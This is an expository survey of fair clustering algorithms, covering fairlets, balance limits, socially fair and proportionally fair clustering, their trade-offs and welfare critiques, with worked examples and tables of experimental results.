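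Chierichetti and colleagues claim that the bound on $d(x,y)$ holds even when the fairlet's centre has to be one of the pair, but it can fail in that case. Suppose a red point is 1 away from another red point and from two blue points, and these three are all 2 away from one another. One cluster centred on the first red point is balanced and costs 1. But the first red point can pair with only one blue point, so the other red point has to pair with a blue point 2 away. Two points in the same optimal cluster can be up to 2·OPT apart, so this version of the argument guarantees a factor of 4. Arutyunova and colleagues obtain the factor of 3 by choosing the fairlet centres carefully from the whole dataset.

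With unequal ratios such as 1:2, the factor is 4, because the flow algorithm can find stars in which every point is within 2·OPT of the centre, and clustering the centres adds another 2·OPT. For k-median, the factors in the original paper are just over 3.73 for equal numbers and 4.73 for a ratio of 1:2. These factors compare the algorithm with the best balanced clustering, so they don't limit how much worse a balanced clustering can be than one that ignores colour. On the line, the fairlet method finds the best balanced clustering, but its objective value is still ten times what it would be if colour were ignored.

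Approximation is necessary because the exact problem is NP-hard. Chierichetti and colleagues proved this both for finding the best fairlets and for fair k-median clustering, for any fixed ratio $1:t$ with $t \geq 3$. They started from the known hard problem of deciding whether a graph's nodes can be divided into groups of $t$ so that each group has one node connected to all the others in it.

For $t=3$ and a graph with nine nodes, each node becomes a red point, and we add three blue points. Two red points are at distance 1 if the graph connects them and 2 if it doesn't, and every blue point is at distance 2 from all other points. With three clusters and a required balance of 1/3, each cluster must contain one blue point and three red ones. A cluster costs 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 if one of its red points is connected to the other two, and at least 5 otherwise. A total cost of 12 is therefore possible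 only if the graph can be divided as required, so a fast exact algorithm for fair clustering would also solve the graph problem.

### The first tests on real records

Chierichetti and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 hospital records of patients with diabetes, 1,000 records of a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, and 600 records from the 1994 US census. They balanced men and women in the Diabetes and Census data, and married and unmarried clients in the Bank data, with a target balance of at least 0.5. In four of the six combinations of dataset and objective, ordinary clustering had a balance of 0 at larger values of $k$. With k-median on the Bank data, three clusters each contained only one group from $k=12$ onwards. The fairlet method met the target but did worse on the clustering objective.

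A balance of 0 isn't strong evidence of separation. A cluster with only one person always has a balance of 0, and k-center is sensitive to outliers, so an ordinary algorithm can score 0 even when the groups don't differ at all. Bera and colleagues' measure, the number of people by which a cluster misses its limits, is more informative. On the full Census data (32,561 records), ordinary k-means missed by up to 773 people, too many for outliers alone to explain. It missed by up to 192 on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card holders and up to 22 on the Bank data (4,521 records).

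In the fairlet tests, the fair cost also levelled off as $k$ grew, at roughly the cost of the fairlets. In *Scalable Fair Clustering*, Backurs, Indyk and colleagues (2019) used the original plots to estimate that the fairlets account for 98% to 99% of the total k-median cost on each dataset at $k=20$. Adding clusters could hardly reduce the total, because almost all of it came from matching people with distant partners.

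On the Census sample, "similar" people may mainly be people with similar survey weights, which statisticians use to scale the sample up to the population. The estimated clustering cost is about 36.5 million for 600 people, or 61,000 each. Age, education level and weekly hours can't produce distances that large, so the distances must come mostly from the other two features, capital gains and the survey weight. Arutyunova and colleagues later rescaled all the features on these datasets because their ranges were so different.

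### Keeping the centres and reassigning people

The fairlet method handles only two groups, but the algorithm by Bera and colleagues handles any number and enforces fairness after clustering instead of before. It runs an ordinary clustering algorithm, keeps the centres, and then reassigns people to them, keeping people as close to their centres as the limits allow. The reassignment is a linear program, which may put 0.6 of a person in one cluster and 0.4 in another, so a rounding procedure then assigns each person to a single cluster.

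If the ordinary algorithm is a $\rho$-approximation, the cost of the result is at most $\rho+2$ times that of the best fair clustering. To see why, let $f$ be the nearest of the ordinary centres to a person $v$, and let $f^*$ be $v$'s centre in the best fair clustering. Send $v$ to $f'$, the ordinary centre nearest to $f^*$. Then

$$d(v,f')\le d(v,f^*)+d(f^*,f')\le d(v,f^*)+d(f^*,f)\le 2d(v,f^*)+d(v,f).$$

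The term $2d(v,f^*)$ contributes twice the cost of the best fair solution, and $d(v,f)$ contributes at most $\rho$ times that cost. This assignment also respects the limits, because it only merges whole clusters from the best fair solution. If women are between 26% and 41% of each of two clusters, they are also between 26% and 41% of the merged cluster.

Rounding can break the limits slightly. If nobody belongs to more than $\Delta$ groups, a cluster provably misses a limit by at most $4\Delta+3$ people, or by at most 3 if the groups don't overlap. In the tests, people belonged to two groups each, and the largest miss was about 3. The k-means objective was at most 15% higher than with ordinary clustering for up to ten clusters, and at most 6% higher on the credit card data. These increases are far smaller than the factor of 10 in the line example, presumably because real groups overlap much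 more in their features.

In the same tests, balancing one attribute sometimes left another unbalanced. On the Census data, clusters that were fair by sex were very uneven by race, although clusters that were fair by race were also fair by sex. Enforcing both often made the clustering only slightly worse than enforcing one did, so a user who has both attributes has little reason to leave one out.

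Later algorithms make different compromises. *KFC* (Harb and Lam, 2020) improved the k-center approximation factor from 4 to 3 with a faster randomised method, but this method meets the representation limits only on average over its random choices. *Fair Clustering Under a Bounded Cost* (Esmaeili et al., 2021) reversed the problem, so the user sets a maximum clustering cost and the algorithm makes the clusters as fair as it can. This would suit a lender with a fixed budget, although the algorithm may exceed the maximum by a constant factor.

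### Exact ratios and the people left out

Exact proportions can be impossible for trivial reasons. In an example from Arutyunova and colleagues, a dataset has 999 red points and 1,001 blue ones. These numbers have no common factor above 1, so only the whole dataset has exactly that ratio, and an exactly fair clustering must put every point in one cluster. Loose limits like those of Bera and colleagues avoid the problem. Arutyunova and colleagues instead drop two blue points and require a 1:1 ratio in each cluster of the remaining points.

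Their algorithm chooses which points to drop while it forms the fairlets, and never drops any from the smallest group. It is a 4-approximation for ratios such as 1:2 or 1:2:4, and a 14-approximation for ratios such as 2:3:3, which contain no 1. On 385 small test sets, they compared it with the usual practice of randomly dropping points from the larger group before running the fairlet method. As they expected, their algorithm had a lower cost. When they balanced race, the smallest groups had so few members that the algorithm could form only a few clusters.

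Clustering that leaves out some data points is sensible for data analysis, but it's less attractive when the clusters determine a service. The people left out get no cluster, and the algorithm excludes them because including them would worsen the clustering objective.

### Graphs and neural networks

Spectral clustering works on a graph, such as a social network, and looks for clusters with few connections between them. It computes eigenvectors of a matrix built from the connections, uses them to give each person coordinates, and runs k-means on those coordinates. *Guarantees for Spectral Clustering with Fairness Constraints* (Kleindessner, Samadi and colleagues, 2019) added proportional representation to this method. The requirement is easy to add because it is linear. If a group is 40% of the population, each member in a cluster counts +0.6 and everyone else counts −0.4. The sum is zero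 only when the group makes up exactly 40% of the cluster. For example, a cluster of four members and six others gives 4 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.4 = 0.

Kleindessner and colleagues also studied graphs whose natural clusters are already proportional. In such graphs, as on the line after the colour swap, fairness need not conflict with the clustering objective. Their method constrains only the eigenvectors, however, so the final k-means step can upset the proportions again. The constrained eigenvector problem is also slow to solve on large graphs. Tonin, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Spectral Clustering under Fairness Constraints*, replaced it with a series of easier problems and reported significant speedups, especially on larger graphs.

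Deep clustering trains a neural network to turn each record into a short list of numbers, then clusters the records by those numbers. Some fair versions train a second network to predict the protected attribute from the numbers, and train the first to make that prediction harder. In *Multi-View Fair Clustering Guided by Cross-View Sensitive Information Discrepancy*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cluster people described by several sources of data. They measure how strongly each source depends on the protected attribute, and train the network to make the numbers from the more dependent sources resemble those from the less dependent ones. A further penalty discourages uneven clusters.

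On five benchmark datasets, Jiang and colleagues report a good compromise between cluster quality and fairness. Their method can handle data that simple distances can't, but its penalty only discourages imbalance and doesn't guarantee any particular balance, as fairlets or explicit limits do.

### Millions of records

The original fairlet method takes at least quadratic time, so doubling the data at least quadruples its running time. The 1990 US census sample that researchers use for large tests has 2,458,285 people, and therefore about 1.5 trillion possible pairs of a man and a woman.

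Backurs and colleagues avoid comparing all these pairs. Their algorithm puts the data in a large box and keeps dividing it into smaller boxes until each is tiny or contains a single point. Starting with the largest box, it removes roughly the fewest points needed to balance each of the boxes inside it, and forms fairlets from the removed points. It then does the same within each smaller box. Most fairlets therefore form inside small boxes, where the points are close together.

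The running time is nearly linear, and the method accepts any ratio $r:b$, including 9:10. Grouping the whole 1990 sample into 20 clusters took 750 seconds, including 349 seconds for the fairlets. Bera and colleagues' algorithm took just under 30 minutes on a laptop to group 500,000 of these records into three clusters. But the theoretical guarantee is much weaker. It includes the term $r^8+b^8$, which is about 143 million for 9:10, so only tests can show whether the solutions are good. On the small samples from the original fairlet study, the k-median cost at $k=20$ was lower for Diabetes and Census but about 9% higher for Bank.

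Mantuano and colleagues dropped fairlets. Like ordinary k-means, their three methods alternate between assigning people to centres and moving each centre to the average of its members, but the assignment has to meet a target balance. The first method solves the assignment as an integer program. The second assigns one group at a time with minimum-cost flow, which is faster but works for only one protected attribute. The third, for the largest datasets, compresses the data into 100 representatives and assigns those. It records how many people from each group a representative stands for, so the final clusters still meet the target.

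The table shows their results for ten clusters, with a target balance of 0.47 on the Bank data and 0.90 on the 1990 census data. Ordinary k-means reached balances of 0.09 and 0.46.

| Method | Bank cost (40,004 records) | Seconds per run | Census cost (2,458,285 records) | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary k-means | 824 | – | 1,619,760 | – |
| Backurs and colleagues | 1,525 | 96 | 2,218,436 | 850 |
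| Integer program | 951 | 363 | – | – |
| One group at a time | 980 | 4 | 1,801,850 | 458 |
| 100 representatives | – | – | 2,038,966 | 3 |

The best fair solutions have an objective value 15% higher than ordinary k-means on the Bank data and 11% higher on the census data. With the older fairlet method, the increases were 85% and 37%. Much of the increase that seemed to come from the fairness requirement was therefore due to a poor algorithm.

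The comparison somewhat favours the new methods. Backurs and colleagues designed theirs for k-median, and Mantuano and colleagues adapted it to k-means. On the Bank data they also ran it with a ratio of 187:402, and large numbers in the ratio slow it down. But the census test used a ratio of 9:10, and the new methods still did better. With only two clusters, ordinary k-means already had a balance of 0.93 on the census data, so a user who checked this first could have skipped the fair algorithm.

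## Clusterings that serve every group and person about equally well

A cluster can contain every group in the right proportion and still have a centre that is close to one group and far from another. This matters whenever the centre serves or represents the people in the cluster, as a polling place or an elected politician does. Abbasi, Bhaskara and Venkatasubramanian (2020), in *Fair Clustering via Equitable Group Representations*, point out that balance can be the wrong goal for electoral districts, because a party with 60% of the voters in every district can win every seat. They and, independently, Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala (2020), in *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*, proposed comparing how far each group is from its centres.

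### How a large group pulls the centres

K-means adds up everyone's squared distance, so 90 people count for nine times as much as ten. Suppose a lender wants to open two branches along a road. It has 90 majority customers, 45 at kilometre 0 and 45 at kilometre 4, and ten minority customers, all at kilometre 7. K-means puts one branch at kilometre 0 and the other at the average position of the remaining 55 people, which is (45 × 4 + 10 × 7)/55 ≈ 4.55. Moving the second branch closer to the minority would help ten people but harm 45.

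| | Ordinary k-means | Socially fair | Groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches at kilometre | 0 and 4.55 | 0 and 5.76 | 0 and 6 |
| Majority's average squared distance | 0.15 | 1.54 | 2 |
| Minority's average squared distance | 6.02 | 1.54 | 1 |
| Total squared distance | 74 | 154 | 190 |

Socially fair clustering minimises the average cost of whichever group fares worst. If $C_h$ is the set of people in group $h$ and $d(j,S)$ is the distance from person $j$ to the nearest centre in $S$, the problem is

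$$\min_{|S|\le k}\ \max_h\ \frac{1}{|C_h|}\sum_{j\in C_h} d(j,S)^p,$$

with $p=1$ for k-median and $p=2$ for k-means. The aim is not equality as such, because a lender could also make the groups equal by putting both branches far away from everyone. In the road example the best solution happens to equalise the averages, but it more than doubles the total.

Equal average distances may also be unfair if one group is more scattered than the other. Suppose group A would have an average distance of 1 if it had all the centres to itself, and group B would have 5. A clustering that gives both groups 6 treats them equally in absolute terms, but A's distance is six times its best and B's is only 1.2 times. Abbasi and colleagues therefore also define a relative error, which divides each group's average distance by the lowest it could have alone. They compare equalising the absolute distances to demographic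 parity and equalising the relative errors to equal opportunity. They argue informally that a clustering can't generally do both when the groups' lowest possible distances differ, much as a risk score can't satisfy every fairness criterion when base rates differ.

### Algorithms for socially fair clustering

Lloyd's algorithm, the usual k-means procedure, moves each centre to the average of its cluster after every round of assignments. Ghadiri and colleagues changed only this step. Given the current clusters, their algorithm, Fair-Lloyd, moves the centres to minimise the larger of the two groups' average squared distances from their cluster centres.

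This step is easy for two groups because each fair centre lies on the straight line between the groups' means in that cluster. If a centre were off the line, moving it to the nearest point on the line would bring it closer to both means and lower both groups' costs. Its position on the line depends on a single weight $\gamma$, which is the same for every cluster:

$$c_i=\frac{\gamma\,\alpha_i\,\mu_i^A+(1-\gamma)\,\beta_i\,\mu_i^B}{\gamma\,\alpha_i+(1-\gamma)\,\beta_i}.$$

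Here $\mu_i^A$ and $\mu_i^B$ are the groups' means in cluster $i$, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the fractions of each group that the cluster contains. In the road example, the second cluster has half the majority and all of the minority. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.9, the majority's share of the population, gives the ordinary centre at 4.55, and $\gamma\approx 0.59$ gives the fair one at 5.76. Raising $\gamma$ lowers group A's average cost and raises group B's, so the algorithm can search for the value at which the two costs are equal. If no value makes them equal, one group has the higher average cost even when every centre is at that group's mean, and the algorithm leaves the centres there. Like Lloyd's algorithm, Fair-Lloyd may stop at a solution that isn't the best overall, depending on where the centres start.

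A simpler method weights each person by 1 divided by the size of their group, then runs any ordinary clustering algorithm to minimise the sum of the groups' averages. With $m$ groups, this sum is between 1 and $m$ times the largest average, which guarantees that a $c$-approximation for the ordinary problem is an $mc$-approximation for the fair one. In the road example, equal weights put the second branch at kilometre 6. The larger average is then 2, which is 30% above the best possible, while the guarantee would allow 100%.

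The factor $m$ is a weakness when there are many groups. Abbasi and colleagues tried to remove it with a linear program, but found that this can't work in general with exactly $k$ centres. Suppose three people, each in their own group, live 1 kilometre from one another, and only two centres can be opened. The linear program can open two thirds of a centre at each home, so each person travels a third of a kilometre on average. With whole centres, somebody has to travel the full kilometre.

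Extra centres get around this. With twice as many centres, Abbasi and colleagues' algorithm for k-median keeps the worst-off group's cost within four times the optimum for $k$ centres, however many groups there are. *Constant-Factor Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair k-Clustering* (Ghadiri, Singh and Vempala, 2022) needs only one extra centre per group to stay within a factor of about 9.9 of that optimum for k-median and 98 for k-means. Without extra centres, *Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair Clustering* (Makarychev and Vakilian, 2021) achieves a factor that grows more slowly than the number of groups.

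### How much the gaps shrank

Ghadiri and colleagues compared Fair-Lloyd with Lloyd's algorithm on three datasets: the Adult census records, celebrity photographs, and records of credit card holders. They gave both algorithms the same random starting centres.

| Dataset | Group with the higher cost | Largest gap, Lloyd | Gap, Fair-Lloyd | Largest rise in overall cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (48,842 people) | Women | 15% | 0 | 2.2% |
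| Photographs (13,232 images) | Women | 11% | 0.4–1% | 4.1% |
| Credit (30,000 people) | Less educated | 12% | 0 | 0.3% |

The gaps by race on the Adult data were much larger. With Lloyd's algorithm, the average cost for Asian and Pacific Islander people was up to four times that for white people. Fair-Lloyd equalised the costs of all five racial groups once there were enough clusters. It took only 4% to 8% longer to run.

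Abbasi and colleagues tested k-median with three centres on small samples, and the results depended heavily on the size of the smaller group. In samples of 50 married and 250 single bank clients, ordinary k-median gave the married clients an average distance of 948 and the single ones 665. A local search for the socially fair solution changed these to about 749 and 739, reducing the gap from 43% to 1%. With 150 clients in each group, ordinary k-median produced a gap of only 22%, and the local search reduced it to about 14%.

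Their census results are harder to interpret. The average distances are above 30,000, so they must again come mostly from capital gains and the survey weight. Making these distances more equal between men and women does not clearly benefit either group. Ghadiri and colleagues avoided this problem by standardising every feature.

Abbasi and colleagues tested fair clustering on the placement of polling places, where distance means how far voters live from one. They used the addresses of about 7,000 Black and 55,000 white voters in Brunswick County, North Carolina. The number of polling places wasn't fixed, but each had a setup cost, which the objective divided equally among all voters. The fair algorithm shortened the average distance for Black voters, who were worse off under the standard method. It helped less when setup costs were high, because it could then open fewer places. Access to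 voting also depends on waiting times, and Abbasi and colleagues cite a finding that voters in mostly Black neighbourhoods waited 29% longer in 2016. They describe a version of the algorithm that limits the number of voters per polling place, but they didn't test it.

### A centre close to every person

Equal group averages can hide large differences between individuals. In the socially fair solution to the road example, the majority customers at kilometre 4 have a squared distance of 3.1, twice the minority's, while those at kilometre 0 have a squared distance of zero.

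Jung, Kannan and Lutz proposed a guarantee for each person that doesn't use protected attributes. If $k$ centres serve $n$ people, each serves $n/k$ on average. So if a person's nearest $n/k$ people (counting herself) all live within a radius $r$ of her, she should have a centre within $r$ too. People in a city therefore have a claim to a closer centre than people in the countryside. The guarantee is usually called individual fairness, although it doesn't compare how similar people are treated. *A Notion of Individual Fairness for Clustering* (Kleindessner, Awasthi and Morgenstern, 2020) uses the same name for yet another requirement, that each person be closer on average to the people in their own cluster than to those in any other. Such a clustering may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

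Jung and colleagues' requirement can also be impossible to meet exactly. Suppose eight people live at the corners of two squares, which have sides of 1 kilometre and are far apart, and three of their homes can become centres. Since 8/3 is about 2.7, each person's radius has to include three people, counting themselves, which makes it 1 kilometre. One of the squares has at most one centre, so someone there has to travel at least the length of the diagonal, about 1.41 kilometres.

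$k$ centres can always be placed so that each person has one within twice her radius, and no smaller factor works for every dataset. An algorithm that does this goes through the people from the smallest radius to the largest, and opens a centre at a person's home unless there is already one within twice her radius. The circles around these centres, each drawn with the radius of the person who lives there, can't overlap. Each circle contains at least $n/k$ people, so there are at most $k$ centres.

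This procedure doesn't try to keep the total distance low. Dabas, Khuller and Maiti (2026), in *Individually Fair Facility Location*, list the best guarantees for keeping it low while also limiting how far each person is from a centre. For k-median, an algorithm can keep everyone within three times their radius, with a total distance at most about 7.08 times that of the best solution that respects the radii exactly. For facility location, where each centre has an opening cost and the number of centres isn't fixed, they reduced the factor for total cost to 1.725, also while keeping everyone within three times their radius.

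They also proved that, for facility location, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee every client a facility within less than three times its radius unless P = NP. In their construction, every client has a radius of 1 and is 1 away from some facilities and 3 away from the rest. An algorithm that stays below three times the radius must therefore choose facilities that put one at distance 1 from every client. This is the set cover problem, which no fast deterministic algorithm can solve to within a constant factor unless P = NP. The result contradicts a stronger guarantee that Liu, Xu and Zhang published earlier in 2026. In tests on real data, though, Dabas and colleagues' algorithm served over 99.8% of clients within their own radius and the rest within 1.5 times it.

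### A centre that no large group would replace

*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) defines fairness for groups instead, and includes any group that is large enough, not just demographic ones. A clustering is proportionally fair if no group of $n/k$ people could all get closer to a centre by switching to the same new centre. It is $\alpha$-proportionally fair if no such group could all get closer by more than a factor of $\alpha$.

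In the example of the two squares, suppose one centre is in the first square and two are at opposite corners of the second. The person opposite the single centre would gain from a new one at her own home, but her two neighbours wouldn't, because they would still be 1 kilometre from the nearest centre. No three people would all gain from any new centre, so this solution is proportionally fair even though it isn't individually fair.

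Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Greedy Capture, grows a circle around every possible centre at the same speed. When a circle contains $n/k$ people who don't yet have a centre, the algorithm opens that centre and assigns them to it. Circles around open centres keep growing and take in anyone else they reach.

The result is always $\rho$-proportionally fair with $\rho = 1+\sqrt2 \approx 2.41$. To see why, suppose $n/k$ people want a new centre $y$, and let $R$ be the distance from $y$ to the furthest of them. By the time the circles have radius $R$, the algorithm must have assigned at least one of these people, $i$, to a centre within $R$, because otherwise it would have opened $y$. Let $t=d(i,y)/R$. Switching to $y$ improves $i$'s distance by a factor of at most $1/t$. The furthest person can reach $i$'s centre by way of $y$ and $i$, which is at most $R+tR+R$, so switching improves her distance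 by a factor of at most $2+t$. The smaller of $1/t$ and $2+t$ is largest when they are equal, at $1+\sqrt2$.

Chen and colleagues also showed that a factor below 2 is not always possible. The gap between 2 and 2.41 remained for seven years. *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) then used a computer search to raise the lower limit to 2.1508. Better guarantees exist for special cases. Greedy Capture achieves a factor of 2 for ordinary straight-line distances, and an exactly fair solution always exists if the distances follow a tree, such as a road network without loops.

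### Why each guarantee implies a weaker form of the other

Kellerhals and Peters (2023) proved in *Proportional Fairness in Clustering* that individual and proportional fairness are the same up to a factor of about 2 if every person's location is a possible centre.

First, suppose a clustering is $\alpha$-proportionally fair. Take any person $j$ with radius $r$, and consider the $n/k$ people within $r$ of $j$. They can't all be more than $\alpha$ times closer to $j$ than to their own centres, or they would switch to a centre at $j$'s location. So at least one of them, $i$, has a centre within $\alpha\,d(i,j)$. By the triangle inequality, that centre is at most $(1+\alpha)r$ from $j$.

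Suppose instead that everyone has a centre within $\beta$ times their radius. Take any $n/k$ people who want a new centre $y$, and let $i$ be the furthest from it, at distance $R$. The others are within $2R$ of $i$, so her radius is at most $2R$ and she already has a centre within $2\beta R$. Switching to $y$ would therefore improve her distance by a factor of at most $2\beta$. The bound falls to $1+\beta$ if centres can only be placed at people's locations.

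An algorithm designed for one notion therefore gives some guarantee for the other, and Kellerhals and Peters showed that these factors are the best possible. They also adapted a condition from the theory of elections that alone gives the best known factor for each notion, 2 for individual fairness and $1+\sqrt2$ for proportional fairness.

Neither notion specifically protects minorities. The ordinary k-means solution on the road is both individually and proportionally fair, although the minority's average squared distance is 40 times the majority's. With 100 people and two branches, the ten minority customers need 40 others to form a large enough group under proportional fairness, and the 3-kilometre radius that individual fairness gives them is easy to satisfy.

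People who live far from everyone else have an even weaker claim to a centre. Suppose five people live at kilometre 0, five at kilometre 1, one at kilometre 1,000 and one at kilometre 2,000, and there are three centres. Each group of five has more than the four members needed to claim a centre, so both notions require one at 0 and another at 1. One of the two isolated people must then travel about 1,000 kilometres. Ordinary k-median would give each of them a centre and make five people travel 1 kilometre. Chen and colleagues proved that proportional fairness can increase the ordinary clustering objective without limit in this way.

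### Conflicts with equal representation

Suppose 50 red people live at one point and 50 blue people live at another, far away. With two centres, one at each point, nobody has to travel. This solution is socially fair, and it is individually fair because everyone's radius is zero. But each cluster contains only one colour. Any balanced clustering has to send someone to the other point, so it violates both fairness criteria, even if they are relaxed by any multiplicative factor.

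Allowing some imbalance doesn't help much. At least one cluster has 50 or more people, so perfect balance would require at least 25 of each colour. Even if the cluster could fall short by 24, it would still need at least one person of each colour. In *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering*, Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2023) used examples like this to prove that equal representation can be incompatible with socially fair and individually fair clustering for any $k\geq2$.

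For proportional fairness, they proved the same for $k\geq5$. With five centres in the two towns, 20 people are enough to demand a new one. One town's centres must together serve at least 50 people, and balance requires half of these to come from the other town. Those 25 or more people would all gain from a new centre in their own town.

Requiring diverse centres causes a similar conflict. Suppose three towns are of equal size, two entirely blue and the third half red and half green. If the three centres must include one person of each colour, the red and green centres are both in the third town, so one of the blue towns has none. Dickerson and colleagues showed that this requirement can be incompatible with all three distance-based notions for any $k\geq3$.

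These are worst cases, and the conflict may be mild if the groups are similar. Abbasi and colleagues measured average distances with and without balanced clusters:

| Dataset | Groups | Ordinary k-median | Balanced k-median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, groups far apart | Majority / minority | 0.51 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 3.48 |
| Census | Women / men | 34,492 / 35,083 | 34,019 / 35,876 |
| Bank | Married / single | 627 / 682 | 622 / 694 |

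Requiring balanced clusters increased the minority's average distance fivefold on the synthetic data, but widened the gap between groups only from 2% to 5% on the census data and from 9% to 12% on the bank data. Some of this increase may be due to the algorithm, the fairlet method by Backurs and colleagues, since later methods have found balanced clusterings with much lower objective values.

### Combining the notions

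When a clustering method cannot meet every fairness requirement, it can penalize violations instead. *UniFair* (Karra, Papanikou and colleagues, 2026) adds two terms to the k-means objective. The first is the average clustering cost of the worst-off group, as in socially fair clustering. The second rewards keeping each group away from the boundaries between clusters, because a small error in the data may move people near a boundary into a different cluster. The paper reports improvements on both measures with a modest increase in clustering cost, but the method has no worst-case guarantee.

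The second term has the same weakness as other group averages. When the second branch on the road moves from 4.55 to 5.76, the boundary between the clusters moves from 2.27 to 2.88. The distance from the boundary to the majority customers at kilometre 4 falls from 1.73 to 1.12 kilometres. But the majority's average squared distance from the boundary rises, because the customers at kilometre 0 are now further away.

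*Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering* (2026) extends proportional fairness to people who care about the other members of their cluster as well as its centre, as students in a study group might. A solution within a factor of 3 of proportional fairness always exists, but the method used to prove this must solve an NP-hard problem repeatedly.

*Constant-Factor Approximations for Doubly Constrained Fair k-Center, k-Median and k-Means* (Funk, Hennes and colleagues, 2026) combines equal representation with diverse centres, two requirements that are compatible. For k-center, Dickerson and colleagues' approach gave an approximation factor of 8. The new algorithm reduces this to 4, with each cluster missing its representation limits by at most two people. For k-median and k-means, the factors are about 10 and 325, the first achieved in polynomial time that don't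 grow with the size of the data or the clusters.

The same method can combine equal representation with individual fairness, even though Dickerson and colleagues proved the two incompatible. Funk and colleagues use a version of individual fairness that only requires each person to have a centre nearby, so the algorithm may assign them to a different one to balance the clusters. In the example of the two towns, a centre in each town meets this requirement, even if half the residents have to use the centre in the other town.

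## Whether a fair clustering helps the people in it

Dickerson and colleagues argued in a 2024 critique of the field that a clustering can meet every fairness constraint its designer chose and still leave all the groups worse off. People care both how far they are from their cluster's centre and what the cluster brings them, but each standard fairness notion covers only part of this. Enforcing one can therefore hurt the groups it was meant to protect. Researchers are unlikely to notice this harm because they usually report the clustering objective and the balance, but not anyone's welfare.

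### Placing facilities and finding structure

In facility location, which dates back at least to the 1960s, the points are people and the centres are places such as fire stations, hospitals and schools. People are worse off the farther they are from a centre, so the ordinary objectives already have an ethical meaning. K-median minimises the total distance between people and their nearest centres, as a utilitarian would. K-center minimises the distance for the worst-off person, an aim economists call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls.

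If balancing the clusters raises the average distance by 15%, a fire service can work out how many minutes that adds to a journey. An analyst exploring customer records can't easily say whether she has lost anything, because she has no real-world quantity like travel time to measure and no ground truth to check the clusters against. Dickerson and colleagues cite a theorem by Jon Kleinberg, who listed some simple properties that a clustering method ought to have and proved that no method can have them all.

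### Distance against what the cluster brings

Dickerson and colleagues write the utility of person $j$ as

$$u_j=f_j\big(d(j,\phi(j)),\,L(\phi,j)\big).$$

The first input to $f_j$ is the distance from person $j$ to $j$'s centre. The second, $L$, is what $j$ gets from being in the cluster, such as the quality of a school or the pay of the jobs that a company advertises to a customer segment. $L$ can depend on who else is in the cluster, since some families want a diverse school. The function $f_j$ can differ from person to person, and the only assumption is that a greater distance is worse when $L$ stays the same.

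One of their examples is a school district where balanced schools force most children in both groups to travel much further. Whether the children are worse off depends on how much a mixed school is worth to them. For a later theorem, the critique uses a specific formula, which with distances in kilometres can be written as

$$u_j=(3-d)+3b,$$

where $b$ is the balance of the cluster. Suppose 100 red children live in one town and 100 blue children in another, all of them 1 kilometre from their own town's school. With separate schools, everyone has a utility of 3 − 1 + 0 = 2. Now half of each group switches to the other town's school, 10 kilometres away. The children who stay have a utility of 5 and those who travel have −4, so both groups' averages fall to 0.5. If the other school were only 5 kilometres away, the averages would rise to 3. With this formula, mixing helps both groups up to a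 distance of 7 kilometres and harms both beyond it.

Even when balance is worth the extra travel, one group may do all of it. Suppose town X has 30 red people and 10 blue, town Y has 10 red and 30 blue, and each town has one centre. Perfect balance requires 20 people to use the other town's centre. They could be 20 red people from X, 20 blue people from Y, or ten of each, which shares the burden. The total distance and the balance are the same in all three cases, so minimising distance gives no basis for choosing between them.

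Dickerson and colleagues give an example of this kind and point out that researchers rarely measure the rise in clustering cost for each group separately. Abbasi and colleagues measured it in the comparison described earlier. On the synthetic data, the whole increase from balancing the clusters fell on the minority, but on the census and bank data the burden was small.

A rule about individuals can also backfire. Under the equitable distance rule, a person's distance from their centre may not exceed a fixed multiple of the distance for people similar to them. If two similar people live next door to each other and one of their homes becomes a centre, that person's distance is zero, so the neighbour's must be zero too. Suppose two such pairs live at opposite ends of a road, with a fifth person in the middle and three centres available. An optimal k-center solution under this rule assigns everyone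 to the middle house. The neighbours in each pair are then equally far from their centre, but four of the five people are much farther from one than they would be without the rule.

The theorem combines the two considerations. Two regions lie far apart, and there are four centres in total. In region 1, red and blue people live so far from each other that a mixed cluster puts them 7 kilometres from its centre. In region 2 they live close together. Each group's average utility is then as follows:

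| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced clusters | at most −1 | at most 5 | at most 2 |
| Socially fair clusters | at most 2 | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| Welfare-maximising clusters | 2 | at least 4 | at least 3 |

The welfare-maximising solution mixes the groups only in region 2, where mixing adds little distance. In the general statement, each group gets at least $3r$ instead of at most $2r$, where $r$ is the short distance (1 kilometre in this example).

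Part of this result is true by definition, since no method can beat a welfare maximiser on welfare. The theorem also shows that the standard notions can lose at least a third of the available utility. The loss depends on the 3 in front of $b$, which makes a perfectly mixed cluster worth 3 kilometres of travel. The socially fair solution might be the best of the three if a perfectly mixed cluster were worth less than 1 kilometre, and the balanced one might be if it were worth more than 6. Dickerson and colleagues call their formula reasonable but don't base it on evidence of what people want.

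### When another step uses the clusters

Analysts often treat records far from their cluster's centre as outliers, which a bank might investigate for fraud. After a balanced clustering, a customer may be far from her centre only because the algorithm moved her. Suppose a bank has 40 red and 40 blue customers with nearly identical features, ten red customers not far from them, and ten blue customers who resemble one another but nobody else. With three clusters, ordinary clustering can give those ten blue customers their own centre, so they don't stand out. A balanced clustering can assign them to a distant centre, in which case the fairness constraint leads the bank to investigate ten people from the same group. An analyst who knows about this problem can avoid it by running an ordinary clustering for the fraud check, as Dickerson and colleagues acknowledge.

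Another common technique is to train a separate simple predictor for each cluster, which works if the people in a cluster are alike. Suppose red customers repay when their debts are below 20,000, and blue customers, who earn more, repay when theirs are below 40,000. In both groups, debts are spread evenly between 0 and 60,000. If the clusters follow the groups, one debt cutoff per cluster predicts every repayment correctly. In a balanced cluster, even the best single cutoff is wrong for one customer in six. A lender using it approves some red customers who will default, rejects some blue customers who would have repaid, or does both.

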